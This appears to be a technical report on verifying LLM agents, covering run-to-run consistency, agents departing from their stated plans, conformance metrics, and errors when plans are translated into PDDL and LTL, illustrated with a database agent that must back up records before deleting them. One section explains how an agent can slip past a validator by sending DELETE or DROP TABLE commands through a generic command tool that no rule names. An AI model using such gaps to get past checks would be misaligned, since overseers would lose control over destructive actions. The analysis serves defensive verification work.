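A model update can change an agent's success rate substantially. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents pass on items such as download links and access tokens unaltered and before they expire. GPT-5 succeeded in 70.7% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 48.5% and GPT-5.2 in about 75%. These were announced releases, and Wang and colleagues recorded the model identifiers so that others could check a rerun for drift. If a provider made such a change without notice, the employer's earlier test results would no longer apply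 to the agent in use.

Tools also add variation. A full disk changes the backup tool's reply, and even two successful backups can produce different messages, for example because each message includes the time. A closed-loop agent's next action depends on these messages. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that small differences in tool responses can therefore make runs diverge even when the model chooses tokens deterministically.

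### How an early difference grows

Two runs with the same text so far have the same probabilities for the next token, apart from rounding, but sampling can pick different tokens, and the probabilities then diverge. Suppose the agent notes in one run that the old records are "obsolete" and in another that they are "rarely used". The second note may make a backup more likely. If the agent in the first run deletes the records without a backup, its tools will return different results from then on, and it can no longer follow the safe plan of backing up the records first.

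*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated runs typically diverge within the first tokens after the shared prompt. At temperature zero they diverge much later, but the difference can still lead to a different strategy and the opposite outcome.

Two runs are more likely to diverge on longer tasks. If two runs that have agreed so far choose the same next action 95% of the time, they are still identical after ten actions in 60% of cases, and after twenty in 36%.

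### How much agents vary in practice

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so they added no variation of their own.

The study compared the order of the tools separately from their arguments, which are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as a date or a search query. For two runs with tool sequences s and s′, the similarity is:

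1 − (edit distance between s and s′) / (length of the longer sequence)

Yagubyan compared the tool sequences of all pairs of runs using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. The average similarity was 0.87, where 1 means that every run used the same tools in the same order. Argument consistency, the share of argument values that two runs have in common at the same step, averaged 0.69. Llama 3.3 70B had the least consistent tool order, with a similarity of 0.71 and 3.3 different sequences per ten runs, against 1.6 to 2.2 for the other models. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" and 0.72 for clearly specified tasks.

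Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because argument consistency did not significantly predict whether a run was correct (r = 0.12). That may be true of search queries, and the measure counts even trivial differences, such as "Alice" and "alice", as variation. But the conclusion would be dangerous to apply to the database agent, which could call the delete tool at the right moment with the wrong cut-off date. The study's correctness test checked only selected arguments, and none of its tools could delete anything.

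60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. This is weaker evidence of early divergence than it seems, because those two steps made up most of a typical run. The easy tasks took 1.9 tool calls on average and the hard ones took 3.0.

Results at temperature zero look more stable. In ContractBench, agents attempted 33 tasks, usually three times each, with a simulated clock and fixed seeds for the test environment. Wang and colleagues describe 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs as "perfectly deterministic", but they do not define what had to match for a pair to count.

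The figure of 86.6% probably measures how often repeated runs had the same result, rather than how often they took the same actions. The paper's plot of run-to-run variation shows rewards, which are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The paper also gives average rewards for 14 of the models, and about 87% of those averages are exactly 0 or 1, meaning that all the runs succeeded or all failed. More than half of these constant results are failures, and an agent can fail three times in three different ways, so the figure probably overstates how often the actions were the same.

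Abichandani and colleagues compare the actions themselves. Their measure, recursive semantic divergence, takes two independent runs from the same starting point and adds up their disagreements:

D = d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …

Here dₜ is 0 if a language model judges the two actions at step t equivalent, 1 if it judges them contradictory and 0.5 if it judges the relation unclear. The factor γ = 0.8 gives later steps less weight. For "log in, back up, delete, report" and "log in, delete, report", the logins agree and the next two pairs each score 1, so D = 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. The comparison stops when the shorter run ends. An agent's divergence is the average of D over pairs of runs, and a small neural network learns to estimate it from recorded runs.

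Abichandani and colleagues tested small Qwen models on eight tasks from each of two benchmarks, running each task eight times at temperature zero. For the 7-billion-parameter model before any extra training, the standard deviation of progress on a task was 36% of the mean on ToolSandbox, a set of general assistant tasks, and 74% on airline-service tasks from τ²-bench. The agents' progress therefore varied between runs even at temperature zero, but we can't tell how much of the variation came from rounding, because the runs also included users' messages and tool outputs.

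Training the model to reduce its divergence lowered measured disagreement from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but left it at about 0.87 on the airline tasks. These figures come from so few tasks and such small models that they are a poor guide to how much a current frontier agent varies.

### Repeatable, correct and robust to rewording

An agent is repeatable if the same input leads to the same actions. It is correct if its runs reach the goal and follow the rules. It is robust to rewording if it behaves equally well when a user phrases the same request differently. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

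The table applies Yagubyan's similarity score to four invented sets of ten runs by the database agent to show how much repeatability and correctness can differ.

| Ten runs | Similarity | Runs that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of "log in, back up, delete, report" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five of "log in, back up, delete, report", five of "log in, report, back up, delete" | 0.72 | 0 |
| Nine of "log in, back up, delete, report", one of "log in, delete, report" | 0.95 | 1 |
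| Ten of "log in, delete, report" | 1.00 | 10 |

The agent that always deletes without a backup gets a perfect score, while the agent that sometimes sends the report early gets the lowest score even though it never breaks the rule.

In Yagubyan's data, consistency and correctness tended to go together. Combinations of model and task with a similarity of at least 0.90 were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the less consistent combinations. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but about a tenth of the runs in the more consistent group were still wrong.

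Training for consistency can also reinforce failure. On one of Abichandani and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent's results varied less after training because it failed more often. Its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 and the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354, which fits a drop from three successes in eight runs to one.

Robustness to rewording needs a different test. Suppose the agent always makes a backup when the user writes "delete the old records and send the report", but never does when the user writes "send the report once you've cleared out the old records". Its behavior is repeatable for each wording, but repeating the first request would not reveal the missing backup in the second. Yagubyan cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, which found that superficial changes in a prompt's formatting can greatly change a model's performance.

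### Fixing the seed and verifying once

A developer might try to remove the variation by fixing the seed, verifying one run and relying on that result from then on. This can work if the model, the hardware, the software, the order of additions and every reply from the tools also stay fixed. The agent then takes the same actions whenever it receives the same input.

If the input is identical, the developer can store the verified plan and execute it again, which takes less compute than sampling a new one and doesn't depend on the server's arithmetic. Developers usually ask the model again because something has changed. The new request may have a different date, the database may hold different records, and the login tool may return a new session number. Verifying the earlier plan doesn't guarantee that the plan the model samples from these new inputs will be correct.

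A fixed seed reproduces the random numbers but not necessarily the action, which also depends on the probabilities. Suppose the seed gives 0.5 after the login. On Monday, the scores for "back up", "delete" and "report" are 2, 1 and 0. "Back up" covers the range from 0 to 0.665, so the agent makes the backup. On Friday, slightly different text changes the scores to 1, 1 and 0. "Back up" now covers the range from 0 to 0.42 and "delete" the range from 0.42 to 0.84, so 0.5 selects the deletion. In a longer text, one extra token can also shift all the later random numbers by one place, so that each later choice uses a different number than before.

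Setting the temperature to zero has the same limitation. If "delete" has the highest score on Friday, the agent breaks the rule even with no random draw or rounding error.

Fixed seeds are still useful. A developer who can reproduce a failure can look for its cause and test a repair on the same case. Exact verification of an agent's choices is also easier when each choice is a fixed function of its input. Either way, the developer still has to examine every input that matters.

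### Why one run cannot show consistency

The backup rule applies to each run separately, so a complete record of one run is enough to check whether a deletion came before a backup. Consistency is a relation between runs, so checking it requires more than one. Yagubyan defines it over all the runs of a model on a task, and Abichandani and colleagues define it over pairs of independent runs. In formal methods, conditions on sets of runs are called hyperproperties. An ordinary LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time, so it cannot express consistency.

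One run can prove that an agent is capable of breaking the backup rule. It takes at least two runs that differ to prove that the agent is inconsistent. Proving that it is consistent is harder, because the next run might be the first to differ. A developer who controls the whole system might be able to prove that it is deterministic. One run per input would then be enough, but the evidence for consistency would be that proof rather than the runs.

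Without such a proof, repeated runs can only estimate how consistent the agent is, and a few runs estimate it poorly. An agent that deletes without a backup in 10% of its runs has a 73% chance of completing three runs in a row without a violation. Even Yagubyan's ten runs per task gave only moderately stable similarity scores. When the study split each set of ten in half, the scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.66.

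## The plan an agent states and the actions it takes

A validator can check an agent's plan before the run starts, but the verdict applies to the run only if the agent follows the plan. A program that executes a frozen plan guarantees this, whereas a closed-loop agent only reads the plan as part of its context before each action. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan "only advisory" because the model chooses each action from the current context, where the plan competes with a growing record of tool outputs, error messages and earlier reasoning.

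### What counts as carrying out a plan

Under the strictest definition, a run carries out a plan if it contains exactly the planned actions in the planned order. A looser definition lets the run include other actions, as long as all the planned actions still occur in order. Formally, a run b₁, …, bₘ carries out a plan a₁, …, aₙ under the looser definition if there are positions i₁ < … < iₙ in the run such that the action at position iⱼ is aⱼ for every j.

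One can also measure how far a run departs from its plan. Companies do this in conformance checking, where they compare the records of a business process with the official procedure. A program pairs each planned action with an equal action in the run, keeping the order, and counts the actions left unpaired. *Alignment Approximation for Process Trees* (2020) describes these as actions that should not have occurred and actions that should have occurred but did not. Each unpaired action normally adds 1 to the total, and the program looks for the pairing, called an alignment, with the lowest total. *I Will Survive* (2022) describes this minimum as an edit distance, although here replacing one action with another counts as an omission plus an addition.

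The table compares five possible runs with the plan "log in, back up, delete, report".

| Run | Exact match | Match with insertions | Alignment cost | Keeps the backup rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log in, back up (fails), delete, report | yes | yes | 0 | no |
| log in, back up (fails), back up, delete, report | no | yes | 1 | yes |
| log in, look up the cut-off date, back up, delete, report | no | yes | 1 | yes |
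| log in, back up, report, delete | no | no | 2 | yes |
| log in, delete, back up, delete, report | no | yes | 1 | no |

Most people would probably say that the agent that retried and the agent that looked up a date both followed their plans. The swapped report is more disputable. The swap does no harm in the model, but an agent that sends the report before the deletion may tell the user something that isn't true yet.

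None of the three definitions separates the safe runs from the unsafe ones. The first run deletes records that have no backup, yet it matches the plan perfectly because the definitions compare only the names of actions, not their results. *COVENANT* (2026), a system that makes agents follow written procedures, treats this as a separate kind of failure, in which the agent carries out the right step without the evidence that the step requires. In the last run, the early deletion counts as a permitted insertion. The later deletion removes nothing because the records are already gone, but it completes the match.

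Changing the costs helps only partly. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) mentions cost functions that penalise only extra actions, and others that treat some steps as milestones and heavily penalise leaving them out. If an employer made the backup a milestone, a run with no backup would get a high cost, but the last run in the table contains a backup, so its cost would stay at 1.

There may also be several equally good alignments. In the run with the retry, the program can pair the planned backup with either the failed call or the successful one, at the same cost. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) works through an example with a repeated action and notes that one optimal alignment is often enough. One is enough to compute the cost, but not to determine whether the planned backup succeeded.

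Liu and colleagues use a score for coding agents that combines three fractions:

- coverage, the share of planned kinds of action that occur in the run,
- order, the largest share of planned kinds whose first occurrences are in the planned order,
- fidelity, the number of planned kinds divided by the number of planned and unplanned kinds together.

The score is the cube root of the product of coverage, order and fidelity. The database agent's last run, which deletes before its backup, gets 1 for coverage, 3/4 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.91 overall. A safe run with two kinds of harmless lookup scores lower, at 0.87, because its fidelity is 4/6. The score was meant for studying how agents work, so an employer who wants to enforce the backup rule still has to check the rule itself.

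### How often agents follow their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' stated plans with their actions on four benchmarks. The most detailed results come from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands such as "take mug 1 from countertop 2". Its 134 tasks include cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine.

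Oota and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B at temperature 1 and ran every task with three seeds. Each model wrote a plan and then worked in a ReAct loop of at most 24 actions, with the plan in its context but nothing to enforce it.

A rule-based program then checked the runs. It removed text that didn't describe an action, matched each remaining step to actions by purpose and target, and accepted a run only if all the steps matched in the declared order. It allowed extra actions and did not check whether actions succeeded. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld runs that it accepted.

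| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 36.7% | 36.5% | 49.6% |
| 6–7 | 21.4% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 8–10 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| All plans | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |

On the other benchmarks, the three models' results ranged from 12% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), 28% to 45% on Mind2Web and 42% to 68% on WebArena (both using websites). The paper's abstract reports a range of 22–45% for ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench together, which excludes Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench.

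Agents could have followed most of their plans and still had these rates, because the program rejects a run if even one step is missing. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step of a six-step plan will complete all six only 26% of the time. Gemma's rate falls faster with plan length than this calculation predicts. Its longer plans were often hierarchical, with goals divided into smaller goals, and the program accepted 0.8% of those, compared with 49.4% of its simple sequential plans. Hierarchical plans averaged ten steps, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of structure. Some long plans may also have hit the limit of 24 actions.

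### People disagree about it too

Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, covering all three models and the program's different verdicts. They agreed on 71. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35, implying that they would have agreed on about 55 by chance alone. By model, kappa was 0.42 for Gemma, 0.37 for DeepSeek and 0.19 for Qwen, though the Qwen figure is based on only 18 runs. The program's kappa with each person was about as low, at 0.31 and 0.34.

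One of the published runs shows how such disagreements can arise. The agent planned to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then do the same with a second pillow. It went to the armchair, took one pillow and immediately tried to take the other. It then carried the first to the sofa and came back for the second. If insertions are allowed, the early attempt is an extra action. But one could also say that the agent tried a different plan, carrying both pillows at once, and returned to the stated plan when that failed.

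Liu and colleagues found almost perfect agreement, a kappa of 0.99, when two people and a program labelled 320 single actions by the phase of work they belonged to. These actions were probably easier to label than average, since the sample contained only the first action of each phase in a run. Still, people seem able to agree on how to label each action while disagreeing about whether the whole sequence carries out the plan.

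Oota and colleagues argue that their program's judgments differ from people's about as much as people's differ from each other's, so its errors are unlikely to come mainly from a systematic bias. But kappa alone doesn't show whether the program is stricter than people on average, which would directly change the acceptance rates. The study is good evidence that agents often depart from their plans, but the difference between 27% for one model and 22% for another is too small to interpret when the judges disagree this much.

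### When leaving the plan is right

A "disk full" message gives the database agent a good reason to change its plan. In ALFWorld, an agent often has to guess an object's location when it writes its plan. If it planned to look for a mug on a countertop but has already found it somewhere else, going to the countertop is pointless.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that made the agent follow its plan, and the results were mixed on whether letting it replan helps. One program fixed the whole plan at the start, and another let the agent revise the remaining steps after each observation. On ALFWorld, the success rate was higher with revision for all three models (63% against 56%, 66% against 55%, and 55% against 52%). On SWE-bench Verified, two of the three models did worse with revision. The highest success rate on ALFWorld, 92% with DeepSeek, came from executing several candidate plans,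 each from a freshly reset environment, and keeping the best result. That method requires an environment that can be reset, so it wouldn't work for an agent that deletes real records.

Liu and colleagues studied plans that developers give to coding agents, in 21,120 runs with four models. The standard plan was to find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, repair the code and check the repair. All four models solved fewer problems without this plan, but each solved between 11 and 34 problems that it had failed with the plan. Between 4 and 16 of these remained for each model after repeated runs to rule out luck. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent with the plan had written a wrong test and kept changing its repair to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and repaired the bug. The researchers caution that the models may have seen some of these repairs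 in training.

When an agent replans, most of the validator's verdict no longer applies. The validator had computed that the state after the backup would be *records-present, logged-in, backed-up*. After "disk full", the state contains only *records-present* and *logged-in*. The check of the actions already taken still holds, and the agent has broken no rule so far. But the validator approved the deletion based on a state that never occurred, and its conclusion about the goal depended on all four actions.

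A new verdict therefore requires a new check from the observed state. Some rules also require a record of earlier events. If the employer allows three backup attempts per run, the validator needs a count of the attempts already made, which the model doesn't store. Each new plan is also a new sample, so the risk of accepting a bad plan can add up. If each round of replanning has a 2% chance of producing a bad plan that the validator accepts, the risk over five rounds is nearly 10%.

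Replanning also makes it harder to measure whether agents follow their plans. Oota and colleagues' rule-based program compares runs with the plan declared at the start, so it counts sensible changes as failures. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, instead have a language model compare actions with the current plan, including any revisions. But an agent could then announce "delete" as its new plan just before deleting, and this would count as following its plan perfectly. Jia and colleagues have a separate judge assess the quality of plans, including whether a revision deals with the problem that prompted it. In their tests, this judge was the least consistent when scoring the same runs again, with an agreement of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. A better prompt raised that to 0.81.

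### Executing a plan while observations match

Asking the model for a new action after every observation is expensive, because the model has to process the history each time. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, let the agent plan several actions at once and continue only while events go as predicted:

1. The model writes up to five actions, together with a short description of what it expects to observe after each.
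2. The program executes one action and compares the observation with the expectation.
3. If they match, it executes the next action without calling the model that plans.
4. If they don't, it discards the remaining actions and asks the model for a new batch.

For text, a small model converts the expectation and the observation into vectors u and v, and the program computes their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|). A value above 0.6 counts as a match. For images, a model that accepts images compares the expectation with the observation. Actions that only gather information have no expectation, because their results are unpredictable. After such an action, the program discards any later action in the batch that does more than gather information, because the agent chose it without knowing the result.

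In one test, an agent tried to put a cup into an oven but failed because the oven was closed. An agent that executed its batch without checking turned on the empty oven and waited. With the expectation check, the program stopped after the failed move. With the same check, if the database agent expected "backup complete" and observed "disk full", the program would discard the planned deletion.

The table gives average scores out of 100 on ALFWorld and two other simulated environments. The figures in brackets show token use relative to choosing one action at a time.

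| | One action at a time | Unchecked batches | Checked batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 (100%) | 83.6 (57%) | 88.6 (65%) |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 (100%) | 82.6 (41%) | 88.9 (69%) |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 (100%) | 56.6 (38%) | 67.8 (71%) |

Across 28 comparisons between checked batches and single actions, the average difference was 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.43. The comparisons share models and tasks, so the true uncertainty may be larger, but there is no sign of a substantial loss.

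It is less clear how much of the success comes from comparing expectations with observations. On ALFWorld, between 76% and 80% of actions had no expectation. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version without expectations, which ended each batch after the first action that did more than gather information. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this version scored 94.8, the same as checked batches and single actions. It used 15% fewer tokens than single actions, while checked batches used 35% fewer. In that test, the expectations reduced token use but did not improve the score.

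The check was accurate on text, with precision and recall both at 100% on 300 human-labelled pairs from ALFWorld, and at 96% and 100% on ScienceWorld. With images, it was right for 87% of failed actions, which leave the scene unchanged, but for only 65% of successful ones, where it had to judge whether the change was the expected one. The threshold of 0.6 is untested for cases where one error would do serious harm. Scores on ALFWorld hardly changed with the threshold, but an agent there can usually correct a missed mismatch later. "Backup completed" and "backup not completed" share most of their words, so an employer would want to know what similarity score the program gives them before relying on it.

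Zhu and colleagues acknowledge two problems that remain even when the comparison is perfect. First, a match does not show that the strategy is right. An agent that follows "log in, delete, report" can expect "records deleted", observe "records deleted" and pass every check. Second, the comparison comes after the action, so it can't undo a deletion. The expectation attached to the backup is the useful one because the program checks it while the records still exist.

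Expectations would be more useful for verification if they came from the domain model. As long as each observation matched the state the validator had computed, and the domain model described the remaining steps correctly, the validator's verdict on those steps would still apply. Zhu and colleagues mention HVR, a 2025 system that monitors execution with symbolic states and PDDL conditions. Their own method needs no domain model, so it is easier to use in new environments, but its expectations are only the language model's predictions.

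### A plan is one output of a policy

Zhu and colleagues write the choice of an action as

aₜ = π(q, oₜ, cₜ)

where π is the policy, q the request, oₜ the latest observation and cₜ the context, which includes earlier actions and observations. A plan that the agent has written down is part of the context. The model produced it at one step and reads it at later ones, where it may influence the next action without determining it.

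A frozen plan is a policy in which the next action depends only on the step number, so a four-step plan has four choices to check. A closed-loop agent can choose differently after every history of actions and replies. If it has four possible actions and each can return "success" or "failure", there are 8 histories after one step, 64 after two and 512 after three. With the starting point, that makes 585 situations in which the agent might have to choose one of its first four actions, before counting differences in the wording of the replies.

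Suppose two agents both write the plan "log in, back up, delete, report". If the backup fails with a "disk full" error, one stops and asks the user what to do, while the other deletes the records anyway. The validator correctly accepts both plans, since they are identical. The runs may be identical too, as long as the disk has space. To tell the agents apart, the employer has to find out what each does after the error or, if an agent samples its actions, how likely it is to delete the records.

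## Actions with no fixed list and no known effects

The count of 585 situations depends on the database agent having only four actions. An agent that can write its own database commands or programs has no fixed list of actions, and nobody has written down what each one does.

### What a validator can still decide

| Action set | How the agent deletes old records | What a validator can decide before the run |
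|---|---|---|
| PDDL list | the action *delete* | whether the plan is executable, reaches the goal and keeps the rule in the model |
| Typed tool calls | a delete tool with a table name and a cut-off date | the same, if each tool has a contract, and whether the arguments have permitted values |
| Tool calls with free text | a general tool that receives the text of a command | which tools the plan calls and in what order, and the effects of commands it can parse |
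| Generated code | a program that composes and sends commands | some properties of some programs |

Typed tool calls are close to PDDL. Zuzuárregui and Carpin use them for farm robots in *As You Wish*. A schema file lists every action the robot can perform, with its parameters, and a program sends back any plan that doesn't fit the schema. For the database agent, a schema could limit the table to one of three names and require the cut-off to be a date. The validator could then check that the cut-off is at least seven years ago. But a schema doesn't describe what a tool does, so someone still has to write a contract for each tool, as in Soteria.

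When an action is free text, a validator can determine its effects only as well as it can interpret the text. Database commands are in a formal language, usually SQL, so a parser can recognise a plain DELETE. The validator also has to recognise other commands that erase data, such as one that drops the whole table, overwrites every field with blanks, or calls a stored procedure whose name doesn't indicate what it does. A parser can't determine the effects of an English instruction to another agent, such as "tidy up the customer table".

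No validator can always tell whether generated code will delete something. Adding a deletion as the last line of a program that deletes nothing produces a new program that deletes a record exactly when the original finishes. A validator that could always detect deletions could therefore always tell whether a program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. A validator can still prove many programs safe, but it must sometimes reject a safe program, accept an unsafe one or give no answer. Soteria bans loops, so it rejects some safe programs.

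### Deleting records without the delete action

Suppose the employer gives the agent a fifth tool, *run command*, which sends any text to the database. The employer expects the agent to look things up with it, so the domain model lists *logged-in* as its precondition and no effects. The agent then plans "log in, run command, report", with this command:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01'`

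The command removes the old records without a backup. In the model, only the delete action can add the fact *deleted*, so *deleted* stays false and the backup rule holds. The validator rejects the plan only because the goal appears unmet. If the user had asked only for a report, the plan would pass. The plan "log in, run command, back up, delete, report" passes even with the original goal, although the same command removes the records before the agent backs them up.

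Rules that refer to tools by name have the same gap. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks agents' workflows before deployment. The paper expresses a ban on destructive operations as `G !tool:drop_table`, which forbids any call to a tool named drop_table. An agent can still delete a table without breaking this rule by sending "DROP TABLE customers" through a general command tool.

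The open-ended command tool causes this failure, not randomness, so removing the tool would help. Even an agent that always produces the same plan for the same request can send the same DELETE command every time, and the validator will miss it every time. An agent with only the four modelled actions may propose "log in, delete, report" in a quarter of its samples, but a validator that has the backup rule rejects that plan whenever it appears.

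Sampling makes the problem harder because agents vary the arguments they pass to tools more than the order in which they call them. A list of harmless commands collected from past runs may therefore not include the next command an agent runs.

The employer can also keep the tool and make the list of four actions accurate again by giving the account that *run command* uses read-only permission. The database then rejects the DELETE, so the delete tool is the only way to remove records, and the validator doesn't have to analyze the command.

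### Reducing the database to a few facts

When an agent needs the open-ended tool, a developer can try to recover a finite model by abstraction. A real database has too many states to list, because every possible content of every table is a different state. Abstraction replaces each of these concrete states with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates:

- Is the agent logged in?
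- Does a backup exist?
- Are the old records gone?
- Has the agent sent the report?

Four yes-or-no answers give at most 16 abstract states, and the agent can reach the same nine as in the original model. Actions need a mapping too, which a parser could provide by sorting commands into those that only read, those that may remove records, and those it can't classify.

The abstract model contains a step from state A to state B if at least one concrete state that maps to A can lead, through some permitted command, to a concrete state that maps to B. It therefore includes everything the real system can do, and usually more. If no path in the model breaks the rule, no real run does either, provided the predicates capture what the rule is about.

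A cautious checker treats every unclassified command passed to *run command* as a possible deletion. After the step, the records may be gone or still there. Researchers in formal methods call this nondeterminism, meaning that several continuations are possible and no probabilities are attached to them. The checker therefore has to follow both outcomes instead of simulating one sequence of states. It rejects "log in, run command, report" because one outcome is a deletion without a backup. It also rejects the plan if the unclassified command only counts records, which is a false alarm. The agent can avoid the rejection by making a backup first, which takes little extra work in this case.

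Abstraction can also hide a violation. Suppose the backup contains the customer table in one run and only the orders table in another. The answer to "does a backup exist?" is yes in both. If the agent then deletes old customers, only the first run follows the rule the employer had in mind. But both runs pass through the same abstract states, so no formula over these four predicates can tell them apart.

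The remedy is a more specific predicate, such as "the backup contains every record that the command will delete". This predicate has to account for the cut-off date and for records that changed after the backup. A program also has to compute its value from the real database. ProbGuard, a system that predicts violations from recorded runs, also depends on this kind of mapping from real data to predicates.

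### Translating plans into formal models

Someone has to write the actions, effects and rules in a formal language, and developers often use a language model for this. In a 2025 study that Dantas and colleagues class as model checking, Ramani and colleagues used language models to translate plans from ordinary language into models for NuSMV, and the expected behaviour into temporal logic. NuSMV then checked the plan models against the expected behaviour. With GPT-5, this method achieved an F1 score of 96.3% on a simplified version of the plan-verification tasks in PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models.

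F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 96.3% doesn't determine the checker's false-acceptance rate. Suppose "valid" counts as the positive answer and the checker accepts every valid plan. If 500 of 1,000 plans are valid, this score means it also accepts about 38 of the 500 invalid ones, or 8%. If 900 are valid, it accepts about 69 of the 100 invalid ones. If the checker instead makes mistakes only on valid plans, it could score 96.3% without accepting any invalid ones.

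The score also depends on how researchers count "unknown" results, where the formal text doesn't compile and the model checker returns no verdict. Leaving those plans out inflates the score of a translator that fails on the hardest plans. A safety check should count them as rejections, since nobody should execute a plan that the checker couldn't process. GPT-5's translations almost always had correct syntax, so this choice should matter little for its score, but it could matter a lot for a model whose translations often fail to compile.

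A correct verdict doesn't prove that the translation was correct, because there are only two possible verdicts and an incorrect translation often produces the right one. Ramani and colleagues leave translations with fully correct meaning to future work.

### How often translations have the right meaning

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a PDDL problem written by a language model has the right meaning. Its benchmark, which has the same name, contains 145,918 pairs of an English description and a correct PDDL problem. The language model receives the description and the domain model, and writes the objects, the initial facts and the goal. Many different files can describe the same problem, so comparing their text isn't enough. A program adds every fact that the goal implies, turns the model's file and the correct one into graphs of objects and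 facts, and looks for a one-to-one match between the objects that makes the graphs identical.

Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote in 2024, 96.1% could be parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the description. In about 70% of cases, a planner could have found a valid plan for the wrong task. The best result was 34.2%, from a Gemma 2 model that Zuo and colleagues trained on the task. Part of the gap was due to format. The models often declared object types, which two of the three domains don't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the evaluation ignored these declarations.

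Dantas and colleagues rely on the range from 24.8% to 34.2% when they call specification the bottleneck in verifying agents' plans. Those figures are now out of date. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems each. Their program accepted a translation only if it parsed, fitted the domain model, led to a plan that VAL accepted, and satisfied a language model acting as critic. The translator had up to three attempts. The results without examples in the prompt were:

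| Translator | Accepted by every check | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the test was easier than the original. The test problems from this and a similar benchmark averaged about 18 listed facts, whereas only 3% of Planetarium's problems have 20 or fewer. The benchmark has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen it in training. Even with GPT-5.5, four of the 59 translations that passed every check described a different problem.

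Results on problems with numbers and durations are harder to interpret. Without examples, GPT-5.5 produced translations that passed the checks in 98.3% of cases but matched the reference file in only 6.7%. Opus 4.7's figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. The comparison allows renamed objects but no other differences, so a correct translation can fail to match. Rosa and colleagues also inspected 24 outputs by hand to test the critic's judgments. The critic agreed with them on 13, which is about chance level, and accepted three of the seven translations that misrepresented the task.

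### When the description leaves out the effects

*PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium supplies the domain model, so the translator doesn't have to work out what an action does. *PDDLCoder*'s own benchmark withholds each action's preconditions and effects and executes the resulting plan in a simulated environment.

In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) also had models write the whole domain. When the descriptions followed the PDDL almost word for word, GPT-4o's translations led to correct plans for 60 of 100 block-stacking problems. Accuracy fell as the descriptions became more natural, and every model scored close to zero on a cocktail-mixing domain with 12 actions.

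Descriptions in ordinary language leave out what people take for granted, for example that a hand holding a block is no longer empty. Newer models can probably fill in such gaps from general knowledge, but they can't use it to determine whether a particular company's backup tool overwrites last week's backup. If the documentation doesn't cover this, the translator has to guess.

A domain model may also be unable to express what the user wants. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six language models from 2025 a domain model and 90 goals in everyday language, 45 of which could not be expressed in that domain. The language models handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of those 45. Such errors were much more common with an earlier prompt, before Balyo and colleagues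 explained to the language models why a goal might be inexpressible.

The database agent could face the same problem if a user asked it to delete old records "except any that the lawyers might need", because the four-action model has no fact about lawyers. If the translator drops the exception, a planner can still achieve the resulting goal, and the validator cannot detect the omission.

### What a proof about a wrong translation is worth

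A model checker proves that a translated plan P′ satisfies a translated rule R′. The result carries over to the original plan P and rule R under two conditions:

1. Everything P can do that matters to the rule also appears in P′.
2. Every run that satisfies R′ also satisfies R.

The model checker tests neither translation. If each is independently right 95% of the time, both are right in about 90% of cases. In the other cases the verdict may still be correct, but the proof is no reason to believe it. Dantas and colleagues call this problem false assurance.

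Mistranslations that cause a wrong rejection are easier to catch than those that cause a wrong acceptance, because the model checker returns a counterexample only when it rejects a plan. A person can compare that counterexample, such as "log in, delete", with the original plan in seconds.

People who know the notation also write formulas that don't match their intentions. Xavier and colleagues' "deploy approval" rule is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. It requires approval after the deployment, so a workflow that deploys first and gets approval later complies. The automaton they define for the rule reports a violation only when a second deployment happens with no approval since the first, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves also passes.

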